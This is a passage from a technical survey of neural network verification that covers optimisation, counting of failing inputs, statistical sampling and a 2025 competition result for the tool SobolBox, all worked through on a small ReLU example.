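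On the digits, bisection solved twice as many problems as MarabouOpt. Strong and colleagues found this surprising and did not fully explain it. One likely reason is that a query at a small radius has tight bounds from the start, while an optimiser that treats the radius as a variable has to start with the whole range. In the running example, both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1 if the radius is 0.5, but between −2 and 2 if the radius can be anything up to 1. Bisection may also find a violation at a moderate radius early and never consider the larger ones.

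MILP did best overall, although MarabouOpt was ahead on both ACAS Xu sets. MIPVerify solved 86 problems that neither of the other tools solved, and MarabouOpt solved 36 that the others did not. Together, the three tools solved 522 problems and left a third of the set unsolved.

The experiment also included gradient methods, which look for a large output without proving that it is the largest. Their median times were all below 0.4 seconds. The outputs they found were often close to the true maximum, but some were far below it. So a good lower limit on the worst case is often quick to find, and the exact methods run for hours to establish the upper limit.

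Both exact approaches and bounding have improved since 2021. MarabouOpt used a relaxation without the sloping upper side of the triangle, which gives an initial bound of 4 for the running example, compared with 3 for the triangle. Modern versions of MarabouOpt and the bisection would probably both solve more problems.

### SMLP at Intel

The closest thing to OMT in regular use on neural networks is SMLP (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024), a tool for designing electronic circuits. Intel uses it to choose settings for hardware such as the transmitters and receivers that connect a computer to other devices. SMLP first trains a neural network, a polynomial or a set of decision trees to predict a circuit's performance from measurements. It then uses an SMT solver to look for the settings with the best predicted performance.

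SMLP looks for a setting that stays good when the circuit varies a little. Manufacturing is never exact, so a setting with an excellent score is of little use if the score collapses nearby. The program therefore maximises a guaranteed value z under the following condition:

```
There is a setting p such that,
  for every setting p' within distance r of p
  and every input x from the environment,
    the predicted performance at (p', x) is at least z.
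```

Suppose the output of the running example is a performance score and x1 and x2 are settings. The highest score is 2, at x1 = 1. If manufacturing can shift each setting by up to 0.1, x1 may end up at 0.9 and the score may drop to 1.8. No other choice guarantees more, so 1.8 is the stable maximum.

An ordinary OMT query requires only that a suitable assignment exists. This condition also contains "for every", so SMLP alternates between two kinds of query. It uses the first to propose a setting and the second to look for a nearby setting or an input that breaks the guarantee. If it finds one, SMLP excludes the region around that counterexample and tries again. The search ends when the guaranteed value is within a chosen distance ε of the best possible one.

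SMLP also provides the partial answers described in the third claim. According to the user manual by Brauße and colleagues, it writes proven upper and lower bounds for each objective to a file while the search is running. It can handle several objectives at once, with real, whole-number and categorical variables.

The problems are small, however. Brauße and colleagues report that Intel's have about 5 to 20 inputs and settings in total. They say SMLP has produced safe and efficient configurations for a number of real devices, so SMT-based optimisation is useful at this size. According to them, dedicated neural network verifiers scale to much larger problems, and in 2024 they were working on connecting some of these verifiers to SMLP. They offered SMT solvers as well, despite the longer running times, mainly because SMT solvers use exact arithmetic.

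### No direct test of OMT solvers

None of these experiments runs a general OMT solver on the standard network benchmarks. Strong and colleagues mention OptiMathSAT and Z3's optimiser but do not test them. They cite an earlier report that SMT solvers using exact real arithmetic scale poorly compared with optimisers using floating-point numbers. No published comparison of either OMT solver with a tool such as α,β-CROWN was found, so the claim that OMT would scale better remains untested.

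Indirect evidence suggests that optimisation would not scale better. An OMT solver's final proof is an ordinary SMT query, and general SMT solvers do poorly on such queries even for the small ACAS Xu networks. Adding an objective would not make the proof easier.

A direct test would not be hard to set up. Strong and colleagues have published their networks and benchmarks, and the taxiway networks, with 32 to 128 ReLUs, are small enough to start with. The test would need to give every tool the same target gap between its bounds and include a bisection that uses the same underlying SMT solver. Otherwise, a poor result could reflect slow arithmetic rather than a problem with optimisation, and a good one could come from a faster solver.

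## Counting: how much of the input space fails

An optimiser would find that the worst output of the running example is 2, but neither it nor a satisfiability solver would show how common bad outputs are. The solver returns SAT for both of the requirements y ≤ 1.5 and y ≤ 1.9, because some allowed input breaks each one, although about 14.1 per cent of the allowed inputs break the first and only 2.6 per cent break the second.

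Model counting measures the percentage of the input space that violates a property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of choosing between two trained networks that both violate a safety property. A satisfiability check returns SAT for both networks, so its answers don't help the user rank them.

### Numbers, areas and probabilities

When the inputs are discrete, the failing ones can be counted. Suppose the sensors in the running example measure x1 and x2 in steps of 0.25. Each input then has nine possible values, which makes 81 combinations, and 11 of them give y > 1.5. Marzari and colleagues call the fraction of combinations that fail, here 13.6 per cent, the violation rate.

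If the inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many failures, and the sensible measure is their area, or their volume when there are more than two inputs. In the running example, each activation pattern contributes its own piece:

```
Both ReLUs active:   x1 > 0.75  and  |x2| ≤ x1         area 7/16
Only h1 active:      x1 + x2 > 1.5  and  x2 > x1       area 1/16
Only h2 active:      x1 - x2 > 1.5  and  -x2 > x1      area 1/16
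Both inactive:       y = 0, so no failures             area 0
Total:               9/16, out of a square of area 4   share 9/64
```

A property can fail even when the share of failing inputs is zero. If the designer forbids y ≥ 2, the failing inputs are the right-hand edge of the square, which has no area.

Measuring failures by area treats all inputs as equally likely, which they rarely are in use. If p(x) is the probability density of the inputs, the probability of a failure is the integral of p over the failing region. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. Then y exceeds 1.5 about 0.13 per cent of the time, roughly a hundredth of the failing region's share of the area.

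A failure probability therefore means little unless the distribution resembles the inputs the network will receive. This is a serious problem for image classifiers because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like random static, which no camera produces.

### Why counting is harder than deciding

The complexity class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Counting the solutions of a Boolean formula is #P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting these solutions is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero.

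Most computer scientists believe that counting solutions is much harder than deciding whether one exists. One reason is that some formulas are trivial to decide but hard to count. A formula without any "not" always has a solution, because setting every variable to true satisfies it. But Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) note in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable. Another reason is that Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with access to a #P counter could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and appears to grow harder at every level.

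Once each ReLU in a neural network is fixed as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear. One linear program can then decide whether a violation exists, but computing the volume of the failing region is #P-hard when the number of inputs can grow. According to Zhang, Ge and Ma's survey, a leading exact method handles around ten dimensions efficiently but may run out of memory soon after that. Randomised methods can estimate the volume in dozens of dimensions, but even a small digit classifier has 784 inputs.

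Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations in a ReLU network is #P-complete too. They used the network from *Reluplex* that encodes a 3-SAT formula, with inputs that can only be 0 or 1, so each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input.

Approximate counting is also hard in the worst case. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true count must be 0 when there are no solutions and above 0 otherwise, so computing it is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability. Practical counters that give this guarantee therefore call a solver many times.

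### Adding up the cases

The calculation for the running example generalises to any formula in linear real arithmetic. An SMT solver lists the combinations of choices that have solutions, another program computes the volume of each combination's solution set, and the volumes are added together. Some tools first merge neighbouring combinations whose solution sets form a single region, which leaves fewer volumes to compute.

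Weighted model integration (WMI) extends this method to unequal probabilities and to formulas that mix true-or-false variables with real ones. If b stands for the Boolean variables, x for the real ones and w(b, x) for the weight of each combination, the result is

Σ_b ∫ w(b, x) dx,

where the integral covers only the values of x that satisfy the formula together with b. When w is a probability distribution, the result is the probability of a failure. For instance, if the density in the running example is (1 + x1)/4, which makes large values of x1 more likely, integrating it over the three failing pieces gives 25/96, or about 26 per cent.

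Weighted model integration (WMI) is the closest counterpart of SMT for probabilities, and with exact integration it gives an exact answer. Paolo Morettin, Andrea Passerini and Roberto Sebastiani proposed it for verifying neural networks in 2024. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that the proposal came without code or running times, so it is unclear how large a network it can handle. WMI has to deal with both the number of cases and the difficulty of each integral.

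### Splitting the inputs into boxes

Boxes are much easier to measure than regions with slanted sides. The exact method of Marzari and colleagues divides the inputs into boxes and asks an ordinary verifier two questions about each one:

1. Does the box contain a failing input? If not, its violation rate is 0.
2. Does it contain a safe input? If not, its violation rate is 1.

If the box contains both, the program cuts it in half and repeats the two queries on each half. For the limit y ≤ 1.5, the running example soon narrows down to a small undecided area:

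| Part of the square | Result | Share of the square | Total failing share is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 up to 0.5 | Safe | 75% | 0% and 25% |
| x1 above 0.75 | Failing | 12.5% | 12.5% and 25% |
| x1 from 0.5 to 0.75, x2 from −0.75 to 0.75 | Safe | 9.4% | 12.5% and 15.6% |

Two small squares remain, and the slanted edge of the failing region cuts each of them in half. Some boxes will always cross that edge, however small they become, so the method finishes only if the inputs are discrete. Marzari and colleagues rounded inputs to three decimal places.

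The exact counter took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Their approximate method, CountingProVe, examines only one small box in each run:

1. Find some failing inputs at random, and cut the current box so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Toss a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
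3. After s cuts, count the failures in the remaining box exactly.
4. Multiply the count by 2^s to estimate the total.

The estimate is right on average even if the cuts divide the failures unevenly. Suppose the program cuts the running example once, at x1 = 0. All the failures are in the right half, so the estimated rate is either 0 or 28.1 per cent, depending on which half the coin picks, and the average is the true 14.1 per cent. A cut at x2 = 0 would give 14.1 per cent for either half.

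CountingProVe turns these estimates into a guaranteed lower bound by multiplying each by 2^(−β), for a small β, and keeping the smallest result from t independent runs. Each result overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest is too high only if all t are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt), or below 1 per cent with β = 0.02 and t = 350. Bad cuts make the bound less useful, because the smallest estimate may be 0. Computing a lower bound on the rate of safe inputs in the same way and subtracting it from 100 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

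CountingProVe took about two hours on the networks with five inputs and five hours on one with ten inputs. It took about four hours per ACAS Xu network and gave ranges 2.8 percentage points wide on average.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

Boetius and colleagues also split the inputs into boxes, but they report bounds on the probability of failure while the search is still running. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes they have proved to fail. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes they have proved safe. The program splits the most probable undecided boxes first and checks them with CROWN, the bounding method that α,β-CROWN builds on. The bounds are certain apart from rounding errors, which the paper leaves aside.

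Both groups measured how often three of the same ACAS Xu networks break one property, which says that the network should not give "clear of conflict" its highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The last two columns come from an exact counter:

| Network | Branch and bound, 1 minute | Branch and bound, 1 hour | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
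|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.30–3.61% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4_9 | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.10–2.61% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5_8 | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 1.96–4.65% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Branch and bound, running on an old desktop computer without a GPU, gave a narrower range for every network after one minute than CountingProVe did after four hours. All three networks violate the property, so a solver would answer SAT for each, but the counts also show that 5_8 violates it about 15 times as often as 4_9.

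The method accepts many input distributions, including mixtures of categorical and numerical variables, and it can compare several probabilities. In one test, it checked whether an income classifier gives women a positive prediction at least 80 per cent as often as men. It finished within half an hour for networks with up to seven input variables, but ran out of time after an hour with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values. In a test with four variables, a network with a layer of 10,000 neurons took about as long to check as one with a layer of ten. This may be partly because the larger networks had learned nothing more complicated than the small ones.

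Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose more carefully where to cut. Their program tests random points in a box, then fits a decision tree whose cuts follow the edge of the failing region, so it leaves large safe or failing boxes whole. With normally distributed inputs, it took 47 to 386 seconds on nine ACAS Xu networks and left 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points undecided. Basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, did not finish any of them in two hours.

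The results were much weaker on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 ReLUs. The program stopped within 34 seconds, but the gaps between its bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues had set it to ignore boxes with a probability below one in a thousand, so a longer run would narrow the gaps. They acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

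### Splitting on ReLUs

Network verifiers usually avoid this growth on images by splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does the same for probabilities. A ReLU split produces regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities are slow to compute exactly, so *BaB-prob* estimates them from random inputs. Its answers therefore come with a confidence level, above 99.99 per cent in nearly all the paper's tests, rather than a proof.

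They asked whether a property holds with at least 95 per cent probability when small random noise disturbs an input, and allowed 120 seconds per query. The table gives the share of queries that each method answered, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Networks | Inputs | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
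| CIFAR-10, ten layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on inputs works better for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and much worse for images. Checking whether the probability is above or below 95 per cent is easier than computing it, because the program can stop as soon as both its bounds are on the same side of that threshold.

### Approximating the failing region

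Another approach is to describe the failing inputs. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them, so for the requirement y ≤ 1.5 the failing region is the preimage of y > 1.5. *PREMAP* (2024) uses flat-sided pieces to enclose a preimage and to fill it from inside.

PREMAP gets both sets from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. In the running example, the upper bound y ≤ x1 + 2 shows that every failure has x1 > −0.5, and this enclosure covers 75 per cent of the square. For the inner set, PREMAP uses the same kind of adjustable lower bound as α,β-CROWN. With both α's equal to 1, that bound is y ≥ 2·x1, so every input with x1 > 0.75 fails. This strip covers 12.5 per cent of the square, out of the 14.1 per cent that fails, and finding it requires no splitting. Setting both α's to 0, the best choice for finding the minimum of y, would leave the inner set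 empty. PREMAP tunes the α's to make the volume as accurate as possible, and splits on ReLUs when the two sets still differ too much. In the example, splitting on both ReLUs makes them equal.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) improved the method so that it works on convolutional networks. Their version, PREMAP2, ran at least ten times as fast as the original PREMAP on control tasks. They also tested image classifiers against patch attacks, in which someone covers part of a traffic sign with a sticker of any pattern. PREMAP2 finished about three times as many of the non-trivial cases as PREMAP within the time limit.

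Every input in the inner set certainly has the stated output, but PREMAP2 estimates the set's size from random points and gives a confidence interval. The set can be more useful than its size, because an engineer could use it to switch to a backup controller whenever an input falls inside the failing region.

### Counting with random constraints

Discrete inputs allow a different method, which can estimate a very large count by listing only a few solutions. Suppose a formula has 1,000 solutions. The counter picks some bits at random and adds a constraint on them, such as "an even number of these bits are 1". About half of the solutions satisfy it. After four such constraints, about 62 solutions remain, few enough for a solver to list. If the solver finds 60, the estimate is 60 × 2^4 = 960. The counter repeats this with new random constraints and takes the median of the estimates. This is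 called hashing, because the constraints sort the solutions into groups of roughly equal size, as a hash function does.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, applied hashing-based counting to neural networks with the tool NPAQ. It works on binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose neurons output one of two values, so a Boolean formula can represent them exactly. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ, and NPAQ guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count.

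The networks had between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, and NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. Among other things, it counted the altered images that a network misclassifies. Listing them is impractical, because an image of only 100 black-or-white pixels has about 75 million variants with exactly five pixels flipped. The counts showed that two training methods meant to protect networks against altered images left them with more misclassified images than ordinary training did. A satisfiability check would probably have returned SAT for all of these networks.

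NPAQ counts every input equally. Its results do not transfer to ordinary networks, because binarising a network generally changes which inputs fail.

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) extends hashing to formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables. Its tool, pact, is built on cvc5 and supports real, floating-point and bit-vector arithmetic. However, pact counts only the distinct assignments to the discrete variables that occur in solutions. Suppose the output of the running example passes through an amplifier with four settings, which multiply it by 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The final value can exceed 1.5 with any of the last three, so pact would return a count close to 3. Each of these settings counts once, although 3.2 per cent of inputs fail at 0.8 and 14.1 per cent fail at 1. Pact can therefore count failing configurations of a system, but cannot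 measure how much of a continuous input space fails.

Shaw and Meel tested pact on 3,119 formulas from the SMT-LIB collection, with an hour for each. It produced a count for 456, while the best earlier tool did so for 83. They had removed formulas for which cvc5 could not find a solution within five seconds, so nearly all the failures were on formulas whose solutions are easy to find but hard to count. The settings guaranteed a count within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with 80 per cent probability, but on 64 formulas with known counts the average error was about 3 per cent.

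### When a small failure rate is good enough

Engineers accept small failure rates for most physical components, and Baluta and colleagues argue for treating networks similarly. Training is partly random, so some failures are expected, and the important question is how many inputs fail.

This is reasonable when failures come from random faults, such as sensor noise, and the distribution in the calculation matches the noise in the real system. The acceptable rate also depends on how often the network runs. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a failure probability of one in a million per decision means a failure about every 28 hours. In a feedback loop, this figure may be misleading, because the system may never enter the failing region, or may enter it once and stay there.

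An attacker who searches for failures can find them even when they are rare. In the running example, only 2.6 per cent of inputs give y > 1.9, but a gradient attack can reach the maximum of 2 from any point where at least one ReLU is active, by moving in the direction that increases y. These starting points make up 75 per cent of the square. If the designer raised the limit to 1.999, only 0.025 per cent of inputs would fail, but the attack would still succeed from the same 75 per cent.

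Volumes are especially misleading when a network has many inputs. If a network fails in a box that covers 90 per cent of the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image, the box contains only 0.9^784, or about 10^−36, of all possible images. A reader of the count would conclude that failures almost never happen, although the box might contain most of the images that the network will be given.

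A designer facing an attacker needs a proof that no failure exists within the attacker's reach, and an ordinary verifier can be much better at providing one than a counting tool. On ACAS Xu network 3_3, α,β-CROWN proved the "clear of conflict" property in 74 seconds. CountingProVe ran for 245 minutes on the same network and property, and established only that at most 2.54 per cent of the inputs fail.

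## Sampling: what typical failures look like, and how rare they are

The designer of the running example knows that 14.1 per cent of inputs fail, but needs examples of failures, chosen fairly from the whole failing region, to find out what those inputs have in common.

"Sampling" can mean either random testing or solution sampling. Random testing draws inputs from a stated distribution, runs the network on each and records how many fail. It is easy to do and estimates how rare failures are. Solution sampling draws only from the inputs that fail, so every draw is a counterexample. This shows what failures look like, but it can be as hard as verification.

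When failures are common, random testing can show both what typical failures look like and how rare they are. About one random input in seven gives y > 1.5, so 700 tests produce about 100 failures. Discarding the safe inputs leaves a fair sample of the failures, a method called rejection sampling. If the limit were 1.999 instead, finding each failure would take about 4,000 tests.

### How many random tests are enough

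Let p be the true failure rate and q the share of n independent tests that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01, that is about 18,400 tests. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so the same number of tests is enough for the running example and for VGG16. Halving the error ε takes four times as many tests.

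An error of 0.01 is far too large if failures should be extremely rare. A user can instead run many tests and hope to see no failures. If the failure rate is at least p, the chance of this is at most

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn),

which falls to 0.05 when n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

A network that fails on exactly one in a million inputs would still pass this test one time in twenty. As with any failure rate, the result depends on a realistic input distribution. The test inputs must also be new. If engineers retrain the network on its failures and then rerun the same tests, the formula no longer applies.

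### Estimating rare failures in stages

With the limit at 1.999, only 0.025 per cent of inputs fail, and a thousand random tests would probably find none of them. Multilevel splitting approaches the failures through a series of easier targets:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and record the share with y > 1.
2. Discard the others, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
3. Move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes y back to 1 or below.
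4. Record the share with y > 1.5, and continue in the same way with higher targets.

The failure rate is the product of the shares. For the running example, their true values are:

| Target | Share of inputs past the previous target that reach it |
|---|---|
| y > 1 | 31.3% |
| y > 1.5 | 45.0% |
| y > 1.9 | 18.2% |
| y > 1.99 | 9.8% |
| y > 1.999 | 10.0% |

None of these shares is small, so 1,000 inputs are enough to estimate each one reasonably well. If the inputs at each stage were independent, the standard error of the product would be about 16 per cent of the failure rate. Ordinary sampling with the same total of 5,000 inputs would produce about one failure.

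*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to 1951 and mentions its use on self-driving policies with many parameters. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) studies a version that sets the targets during the run, so the user does not have to choose them in advance. For instance, each target can be set to keep the best tenth of the inputs.

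*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to neural networks. The method could reproduce the answers of formal verifiers on benchmark problems, and it scaled to larger networks. Any violation it finds is real, but when it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate.

The method assumes that inputs near a failure have higher scores than other inputs, and that small random steps can reach every part of the region above each target. Suppose a network's output rises gently to 1.8 over a wide area and exceeds 1.999 only in a tiny spot elsewhere, surrounded by inputs where y = 0. The copies would gather in the wide area, and the estimated failure rate would be zero. Each copy also needs enough steps to move well away from the input it started from. Otherwise the copies are nearly identical, and the estimate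 is less precise than one from the same number of independent inputs.

### Why a solver's counterexamples are unrepresentative

An SMT solver can find a failure that random tests would almost never hit, but the failures it finds are not typical. Simplex stops at corners of the region it searches, and in the optimisation run it returned (1, 1). A gradient attack on the running example also ends at x1 = 1 if it runs for long enough. Both results have x1 at its maximum, but x1 averages 0.85 over the failing region and is below 0.75 in one failure out of nine.

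Running the solver again does not help much. Peled, Rothenberg and Itzhaky (2022) note in *SMT Sampling via Model-Guided Approximation* that most solvers tend to return similar solutions on successive calls. The user could forbid each returned solution, but with real numbers there is always another one next to it, such as (1, 0.999) after (1, 1).

### SMT samplers

An SMT sampler uses a solver to find a few solutions, called seeds, and produces many more from each seed with little or no further solving. SMTSampler, which works on bit-vectors, picks a random assignment and uses MaxSMT to find the solution closest to it. It turns this seed into a list of conditions, such as "bit 3 of x1 is 1", and negates them one at a time to find similar solutions. Finally, it combines the changes from several of these solutions to produce new candidates.

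Peled and colleagues' tool, MeGASampler, works on integers and widens each seed into a box of solutions. Take the version of the running example with inputs in steps of 0.25, and let a = 4·x1 and b = 4·x2, so that both are whole numbers from −4 to 4. With both ReLUs active, a failure has to satisfy:

```
a + b ≥ 0        first ReLU active
a - b ≥ 0        second ReLU active
2a > 6           output above 1.5
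```

Suppose the seed is a = 4, b = 0. Then a + b is 4 above its limit, and MeGASampler splits this slack equally, so a and b can each fall by up to 2. In the same way, the second condition lets b rise by up to 2. The third keeps a at 4. Every point with a = 4 and b between −2 and 2 is therefore a failure, so one seed yields five of the network's 11 failures.

This method would fail on the full encoding of a network, because most of the encoding consists of equations such as z1 = x1 + x2, which have no slack. These equations must be eliminated first, as they were here.

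Peled and colleagues compared MeGASampler with an adapted version of SMTSampler on 420 formulas, with 15 minutes for each. On one family, MeGASampler produced about 90,600 solutions per formula from an average of seven seeds, while SMTSampler produced 53. But SMTSampler's solutions were more varied, scoring 80 per cent on a measure of how many bits inside the formula took both values, compared with 31 per cent for MeGASampler's. Neither tool guarantees that all solutions are equally likely.

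Newer samplers are designed to produce more varied solutions. *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025) criticises MeGASampler because solutions grown from one seed resemble each other, and because its MaxSMT calls take a lot of time. *Towards Comprehensive Sampling of SMT Solutions* (2025) presents PanSampler, which is designed to exercise as much of a formula as possible with few solutions. In tests on real software, it needed 33 to 76 per cent fewer test cases to detect the same faults.

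A varied sample is useful for software testing, where one test per bug is enough, but it does not show which failures are typical. In the running example, a sampler designed for variety might draw equally from the three activation patterns that contain failures, although 78 per cent of failures have both ReLUs active. These samplers also work on integers or bit-vectors, so they suit quantised networks better than ordinary ones.

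### Random walks through the failing region

For real inputs, geometry offers another method. Once every ReLU has a fixed side, the failing inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides. A random walk called hit-and-run can sample it:

1. Start at any point inside the polytope.
2. Choose a random direction, and find where the line through the point leaves the polytope on each side.
3. Move to a random point on the line between those two places, and repeat from step 2.

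Suppose the walk starts at the failure (0.9, 0) in the running example and first moves vertically. With both ReLUs active, x2 can lie anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, so the walk might move to (0.9, 0.4). A horizontal step could then take it to any x1 between 0.75 and 1. After enough steps, the probability that the walk is in any given part of the polytope is proportional to that part's volume. László Lovász and Santosh Vempala proved in 2004 that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, although long, thin polytopes take longer. An SMT solver can supply the starting point, and the solver's bias towards corners matters less the longer the walk continues.

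This walk never leaves its activation pattern, so it would miss 22 per cent of the failures in the example. To cover every pattern, a sampler needs a list of the patterns that contain failures and the volume of the failing region in each, which means solving the counting problem first. It can then choose a pattern with probability proportional to that volume, here 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9, and walk inside the failing region. If it chose the three patterns equally often, two-thirds of its samples would come from regions that contain only two-ninths of the failures.

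The walk can also cross from one pattern to another. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear along any line, so a program can find every failing stretch of the line and choose a point from all of them. On the line x2 = 0.9, for example, failures run from x1 = 0.6 to x1 = 1, and the pattern changes at x1 = 0.9, where the second ReLU becomes active. This walk eventually reaches every part of the failing region that has any volume, but it may take extremely long to move between two parts that are small and far apart.

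A third possibility is to sample from the flat-sided pieces that *PREMAP* computes. Drawing points from an enclosure of the failing region and rejecting the safe ones gives a fair sample of the failures. In the running example, the first enclosure, x1 > −0.5, raises the share of draws that fail from 14 to 19 per cent, and splitting on the ReLUs would raise it further. Drawing from the inner set, which lies entirely within the failing region, requires no rejection but misses every failure outside that set.

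### Counting and sampling are equally hard

In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that, for a large class of problems, a fast method for approximately counting solutions can be turned into a fast method for sampling them near-uniformly, and vice versa. Near-uniform sampling draws every solution with almost the same probability.

For example, of the 11 failures of the network with stepped inputs, five have x2 above zero, one has x2 = 0 and five have x2 below zero. A sampler given these counts chooses one of the groups with probability 5/11, 1/11 or 5/11. It then divides that group by another property and chooses again in the same way until one input remains, so each failure has a probability of 1/11. Conversely, a program that can sample but not count can use its samples to estimate the total. If 5/11 of them have x2 above zero, the estimate is 11/5 times the size of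 that group. The program estimates the size of the group in the same way, by sampling within it, until it reaches a group small enough to list.

The theorem requires the problem to be self-reducible, meaning that fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Network queries with discrete inputs meet this condition, because restricting the allowed inputs produces another query. The counts must also be accurate for every smaller problem, because errors multiply. If the probability of each of 100 choices is 1 per cent too high, the final probability is 2.7 times the correct value.

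The theorem does not make either task easy. A sampler that always returned a failure when one existed would also decide satisfiability, so sampling solutions is at least as hard as verification in the worst case.

### SobolBox in the 2025 competition

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, uses samples in place of a proof. It tests points from a Sobol sequence, which are spread more evenly than random draws, and uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further. It then gives the resulting output range to Z3 and returns UNSAT if no forbidden output lies in that range. Das, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, calls this answer "high-confidence but unsound".

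*BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) describes the algorithm of a closely related tool. The tool's proof fails because it treats the highest sampled output as an upper limit on the maximum, when that output is only a lower limit. Suppose the requirement for the running example is y ≤ 1.9 and the search stops at 1.8. The tool adds "y ≤ 1.8" to the formula, and Z3 correctly reports that this contradicts y > 1.9. The tool then reports that the property holds, although (1, 0) gives y = 2. Local search would probably find the maximum of a network this small, but on a larger one it can stop at a lower peak.

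The related tool tests 20 points per input, or 600 for a network with 30 inputs. If these were independent random tests and all passed, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.5 per cent.

SobolBox came last of the seven tools in 2025. Under the main scoring rule, it was credited for 1,439 answers (317 violations and 1,122 proofs) and penalised for 55. The organisers also rescored the results with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, because rounding differs between machines. About a third of SobolBox's credited proofs then became penalties, leaving it with 740 credited proofs and 437 penalties. Its 317 credited violations did not change.

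All 382 of the lost proofs were about the sentence classifiers. The scores with the tolerance are more believable, because the main rule gave α,β-CROWN credit for 647 violations on this benchmark and SobolBox credit for 795 proofs. There were only 1,080 queries, so at least 362 of them earned points for opposite answers. These are some of SobolBox's results with the tolerance:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | Credited | Penalised |
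|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 161 | 1 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 1–308 | 194 | 107 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 1,080 | 628 | 403 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 2–100 | 100 | 10 | 33 |

SobolBox did best on networks with few inputs, where a modest number of points can cover the space. Network size mattered much less, because testing a point only requires running the network. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, and two of the other tools solved only 17 and 18 of the 32 queries on them. But only the other tools' proofs show that SobolBox's 15 UNSAT answers on these queries were correct.

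With 30 inputs, the allowed box has about a billion corners, so a few hundred points leave nearly all of them untested. The logic puzzles are difficult for another reason, since every input in a solution must be exactly 0 or 1. All 33 penalties on these puzzles were for satisfiable ones. Some may have been for faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs, because Kaulen and colleagues count the two together and SobolBox received no credit for any unsatisfiable puzzle.

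### Using samples alongside proofs

Engineers can use samples to find what causes a failure. From the single counterexample (1, 1), an engineer might guess that the running example fails when both inputs are large. In a hundred random failures, x1 would always be above 0.5 and x2 would be spread over its whole range, which suggests that x1 is the cause. MeGASampler's boxes can be even more informative, because every point in a box is a failure.

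Engineers can also add failures to the training data. If they used only (1, 1) and similar points, the retrained network might still fail at (0.6, 0.95), where y is 1.55. A fair sample makes such gaps less likely. Retraining can create new failures elsewhere, so the new network must be verified too.

Before attempting a long proof, a user can run a few thousand tests on every property. If the tests find no failure, the margin between the worst sampled output and the limit gives a rough idea of how hard the proof will be, so the user can give more time to the properties with the smallest margins.

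## Checking the answers

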